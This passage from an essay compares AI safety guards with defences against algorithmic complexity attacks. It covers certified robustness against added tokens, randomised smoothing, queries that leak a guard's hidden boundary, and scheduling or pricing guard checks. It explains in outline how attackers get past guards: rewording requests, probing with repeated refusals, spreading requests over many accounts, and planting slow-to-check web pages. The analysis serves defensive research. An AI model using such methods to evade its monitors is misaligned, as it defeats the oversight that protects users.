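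A pass would also have been a limited guarantee, because the proof covers only the last layer and doesn't show that the earlier layers will place a new harmful text inside the box. For the most accurate classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing.

### How narrow the current guarantees are

Certified robustness is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter a guard's verdict on a text it already classifies correctly. Because the proof starts from a correct verdict, it doesn't require a general definition of harm. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives such a proof for attacks that add tokens to a harmful prompt.

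One defence removes tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a filter on every shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, the version with 20 tokens removed is the original request. If the filter flags that request, the attack fails, whatever the added tokens were.

With Llama 2 as the filter, the method was certified to detect 92% of a set of harmful prompts even with endings of up to 20 tokens added. It also labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly. The 92% is the share of the original harmful prompts that the filter recognised, and the proof guarantees the same rate for the altered prompts but not a higher one.

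The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Protecting against an added ending of up to 20 tokens requires 21 checks. If the attacker can insert a block of that length anywhere in a prompt, a 100-token prompt needs about 2,000 checks. If the added tokens can be scattered, the method must try every way of removing up to 20 of the 100 tokens, which is more than 10²⁰ combinations. A defence against wrong verdicts can therefore create the kind of running-time problem that algorithmic complexity attacks exploit. Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions, one of which caught over 90% of attacks from a known method with 30% of the checks, but these have no guarantee.

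Kumar and colleagues proved nothing about harmless prompts, because they thought nobody would want their own harmless request refused. Zhang and colleagues later demonstrated refusal attacks, which make this omission more serious.

Randomised smoothing is a more general method. The guard checks many randomly altered copies of a text and averages the results, which limits the effect of changing a few tokens. If the guard hides each token with a probability of 90%, it hides both of any two tokens in 81% of copies, so changing those two can move the average by at most 19 percentage points. It hides all of any ten tokens in only 35% of copies, so changing those ten could move the average by up to 65 points. Hiding more of the text strengthens the guarantee but leaves the guard less text to judge.

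In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculated such guarantees for a version that replaces tokens with random ones. They certified a safety detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. When the attacker could change only a section at the end, they certified a detector based on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41 changed tokens.

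More recent work hasn't removed this limitation. An earlier certificate assumed that changing enough characters always breaks an attack, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces that certainty with a probability. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) still measures an attack by the number of tokens it substitutes, inserts or deletes.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantees weaken further over a conversation. If each turn has a guaranteed 95% chance of staying safe, multiplying the chances guarantees only a 60% chance that the whole conversation stays safe after ten turns, and 36% after 20. Additional assumptions about how conversations develop can raise the guarantee. In one example with a 90% chance per turn, they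 raised it from 12% to 24% after 20 turns. However, the paper's experiments certified the models only against edits of a few characters, usually five, and not against changes of meaning.

These guarantees are real, but they don't cover the most obvious attack, which is to reword the whole request without changing what it asks for. Such rewording alters far more than two or six tokens.

Guards that use much less computation than the model they protect also face a theoretical limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that if time-lock puzzles exist (messages that take a set amount of computation to open), some specially built models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. They concede that the behaviour of these models may be contrived.

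### How repeated answers wear down a secret

Secret randomness works well for hash tables partly because a table stays correct whichever bucket a key goes into. Its designers can therefore make the choice of bucket look completely random. A guard's verdict has to depend on what the text means, so its designers can randomise how the guard reaches a verdict, but not the verdict itself.

The output of a keyed hash also normally stays inside the program. Cheung relies on this for V8's new hash, although SipHash's designers did not. By contrast, a guard that visibly refuses requests reveals its decision every time, and so a little about where the boundary lies.

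In *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, Hardt and Woodruff (2012) studied how quickly answers can reveal a secret, in a setting simple enough for proofs. A linear sketch summarises a list of n numbers as k weighted sums, with k usually much smaller than n. The weights are random and secret. A program can use the sums to estimate properties of the list, such as the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, without storing the list.

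If somebody chooses all the lists in advance, the number of questions a good sketch can answer grows exponentially with k. Hardt and Woodruff proved that this no longer holds when each list can depend on earlier answers. In outline, every answer is slightly correlated with the secret weights. An attacker who combines enough answers learns what the sketch can and cannot detect, and can then find lists on which it often gives wrong estimates. The number of questions the attacker needs grows only as a power of k, unless k is almost as large as n. The attack works even if every answer is only yes or no.

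Cohen and Stemmer (2026) showed in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* that roughly k² questions are enough. With k = 1,000, that is on the order of a million questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The limit holds even if the program knows the attack and changes how it answers after every question. Known defences that make each answer reveal less also last for about k² questions, so they can't be improved much for estimates of ordinary precision.

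More precise answers reveal the secret faster. For a large enough sketch, making the estimates ten times as precise means the secret lasts for roughly a hundredth as many questions. More copies of the secret make it last longer. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes a general method that needs about √t independent copies to answer t questions. Ten times as many copies therefore last for about a hundred times as many questions, which is still much slower than exponential growth.

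These theorems don't apply directly to AI guards, because a language classifier isn't a linear sketch and an attacker can't adjust the features of a text as freely as the numbers in a list. But Cohen and Stemmer describe their result as a limit on defending a fixed, compressed representation by changing the rule that reads it. Retraining a probe while leaving the underlying model unchanged is a similar defence, so frequent retraining may not keep the probe's weaknesses secret.

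Operators can also replace a secret before attackers learn enough to exploit it. A restarted server gets a new hash seed unrelated to the old one, but a guard retrained on mostly the same examples may have many of the same weaknesses. A company could instead hide the guard's verdicts by using a monitor that alerts staff without refusing anything, but then a harmful answer might reach the user before anybody acts.

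Chakraborty, Saia and Young (2023) point out in *Defending Hash Tables from Subterfuge with Depth Charge* that a secret can also leak when several machines share a hash table, because an attacker who compromises one machine may learn the secret for all of them. They, like Atre and colleagues, designed defences that work without a secret, by making senders use more of their own resources to submit inputs that take more work to process.

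### Serving the cheapest traffic first

Many network devices process packets in the order they arrive, so a small packet that takes a long time to process delays everything behind it. Atre and colleagues measure the harm with a displacement factor, the amount of legitimate traffic lost divided by the amount of attack traffic sent. They cite an attack with a factor of 12,000 on Open vSwitch, a program that directs network traffic.

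SurgeProtector changes the order in which a device processes packets. It estimates how long each packet will take, divides this by the packet's size in bits, and processes the packet with the lowest result first. The device still processes everything when it has spare capacity, but when it is overloaded, the packets that need the most work per bit wait longest, and it drops them if it runs out of space.

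An attacker who sends small packets that are slow to process therefore mostly delays their own traffic. To get ahead of honest packets, attack packets must need no more work per bit than those packets do, and the attacker then has to send at least as much traffic as they displace. Atre and colleagues proved that, if the estimates are correct, the displacement factor never exceeds 1, whatever algorithm the device runs. No such limit exists if the device processes packets in order of arrival. Sharing time equally among users doesn't help either, because an attacker can forge addresses and pose as many users.

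In a test with 10 Gb/s of honest traffic, adding 0.1 Gb/s of attack traffic cut the honest traffic that Pigasus, an intrusion detector, processed to 4.11 Gb/s in the original order. With SurgeProtector, Pigasus still processed 9.96 Gb/s. In simulations of the same component, SurgeProtector reduced the worst displacement factor, the amount of honest traffic lost per unit of attack traffic, from 313 to 0.4.

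Atre and colleagues prefer this approach to work caps because a cap rejects difficult honest traffic even when the device has time to process it. In the earlier example of an overloaded AI guard, starting with the requests that need the least work would use 69.3 of the 100 available units on the ordinary requests. The other 30.7 would be enough to check about 73% of the slow requests, whereas the 10-unit cap left every slow request without a verdict.

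This requires predicting which requests will be slow. The length of the text is a good guide for a classifier, but the length of a reasoning guard's analysis is harder to predict. SurgeProtector's imperfect estimates for Pigasus raised the displacement factor by no more than about 0.05. Chiang, Atre and Sadok (2022) found that the harm stays limited with some kinds of inexact estimate, but that interrupting and rescheduling misjudged jobs can remove the limit, because an attacker can then exploit the estimates for honest traffic. A reasoning guard may therefore gain a new weakness if it uses the obvious solution, which is to start every check and move the long ones to the back of the queue.

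Cost-based scheduling suits guards that fail closed. If a guard fails open, an attacker would want to be last in the queue, where a request might be let through unchecked.

The proof for SurgeProtector assumes that attackers can make only their own packets slow to process. This assumption fails for AI agents, because a stranger's web page can prolong the check on a trusted user's agent, as in the attacks that Zhou and colleagues studied. The scheduler would then delay the user, while the person who wrote the page would lose nothing, though the scheduler could still protect other users of the guard.

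### Charging for the work

Depth Charge, the system that Chakraborty and colleagues designed, requires users of a hash table to demonstrably use computation, bandwidth or another resource for each request. Adding or finding an item requires more of this resource the further down its bucket's list the item is.

Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 items to one bucket, and adding the item at position d takes d units of work. The total is 1 + 2 + … + 1,000, or 500,500 units. If an honest user then adds an item to the same bucket, it takes 1,001 units. To double the work for that user's request, the attacker has to do roughly four times as much work. In general, the work for a single honest request grows with the square root of the attacker's total work, plus a small amount for ordinary collisions.

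Chakraborty and colleagues proved this even for an attacker who knows the hash function and can create any number of colliding items without spending resources. Whenever someone looks up an item, the system also moves it to the front of its list. Honest users' items therefore don't stay at the back after an attack stops, and an attacker has to keep spending resources to push them down again.

An AI provider could similarly charge for the tokens that a reasoning guard writes. This would make overloading the guard more expensive, and providers already charge for tokens. But the price would reveal how much analysis each request triggered, and an attacker could use it as a score, much as SlowFuzz used instruction counts. People with legitimate but sensitive questions might also pay more than other users.

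Charging for the guard's work does little to prevent wrong verdicts, because a request that the guard wrongly approves may take little computation to check. A closer equivalent would be to raise the price after each refusal. If the price were one unit for the first refusal, two for the second, and so on, an attacker would pay 500,500 units for 1,000 refusals, compared with 1,000 at a flat price of one unit. But an attacker who spread the refusals evenly over 100 accounts would pay only 5,500. Depth Charge avoids this problem because its price depends on the item's position in a shared list, regardless of who added it. Refused requests have no such list, so the provider would have to link the attacker's accounts. An innocent biologist whose requests are often refused would also face rising prices.

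### Objections to the comparison

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that the comparison is misleading. A slow input does harm by delaying other work, and enough spare capacity can absorb the delay, but one wrongly approved request may do lasting harm however much capacity the guard has. A yes or no also guides an attacker's search less well than a running time does. And a hash table has an exact specification, while people disagree about whether a particular chemistry question is harmful. On this view, the best software repairs succeeded because of properties that AI guards lack.

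The objection about feedback is the easiest to answer. Hardt and Woodruff showed that, at least in their setting, an attacker can defeat a hidden system using only yes-or-no answers.

Slowness and wrong verdicts are different problems, but both have occurred in software. Snort missed attacks when it was overloaded and when its regex library stopped before completing a match. In these cases, the damage depended on how the system handled an unfinished check. Designers of AI guards with time limits must also decide how to handle unfinished checks.

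The lack of an exact specification for AI safeguards is harder to answer. A specification isn't enough on its own, since DNSSEC had a detailed one and was still vulnerable. But once engineers found the problem, they could state what a resolver should never do and enforce it by counting operations. Nobody can state and enforce a similar rule that covers every harmful request a guard might approve.

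The comparison is therefore easier to defend in a narrower form. Limiting a guard's work, deciding how it fails and restricting what attackers can learn don't require a complete definition of harm, so the software record is useful evidence about how to do them. It gives much less reason to expect a permanent fix for wrong verdicts. A company that runs an AI guard still has to find out which requests the guard misjudges, whereas Java's developers no longer need to know which keys collide, because their trees handle every set of keys.
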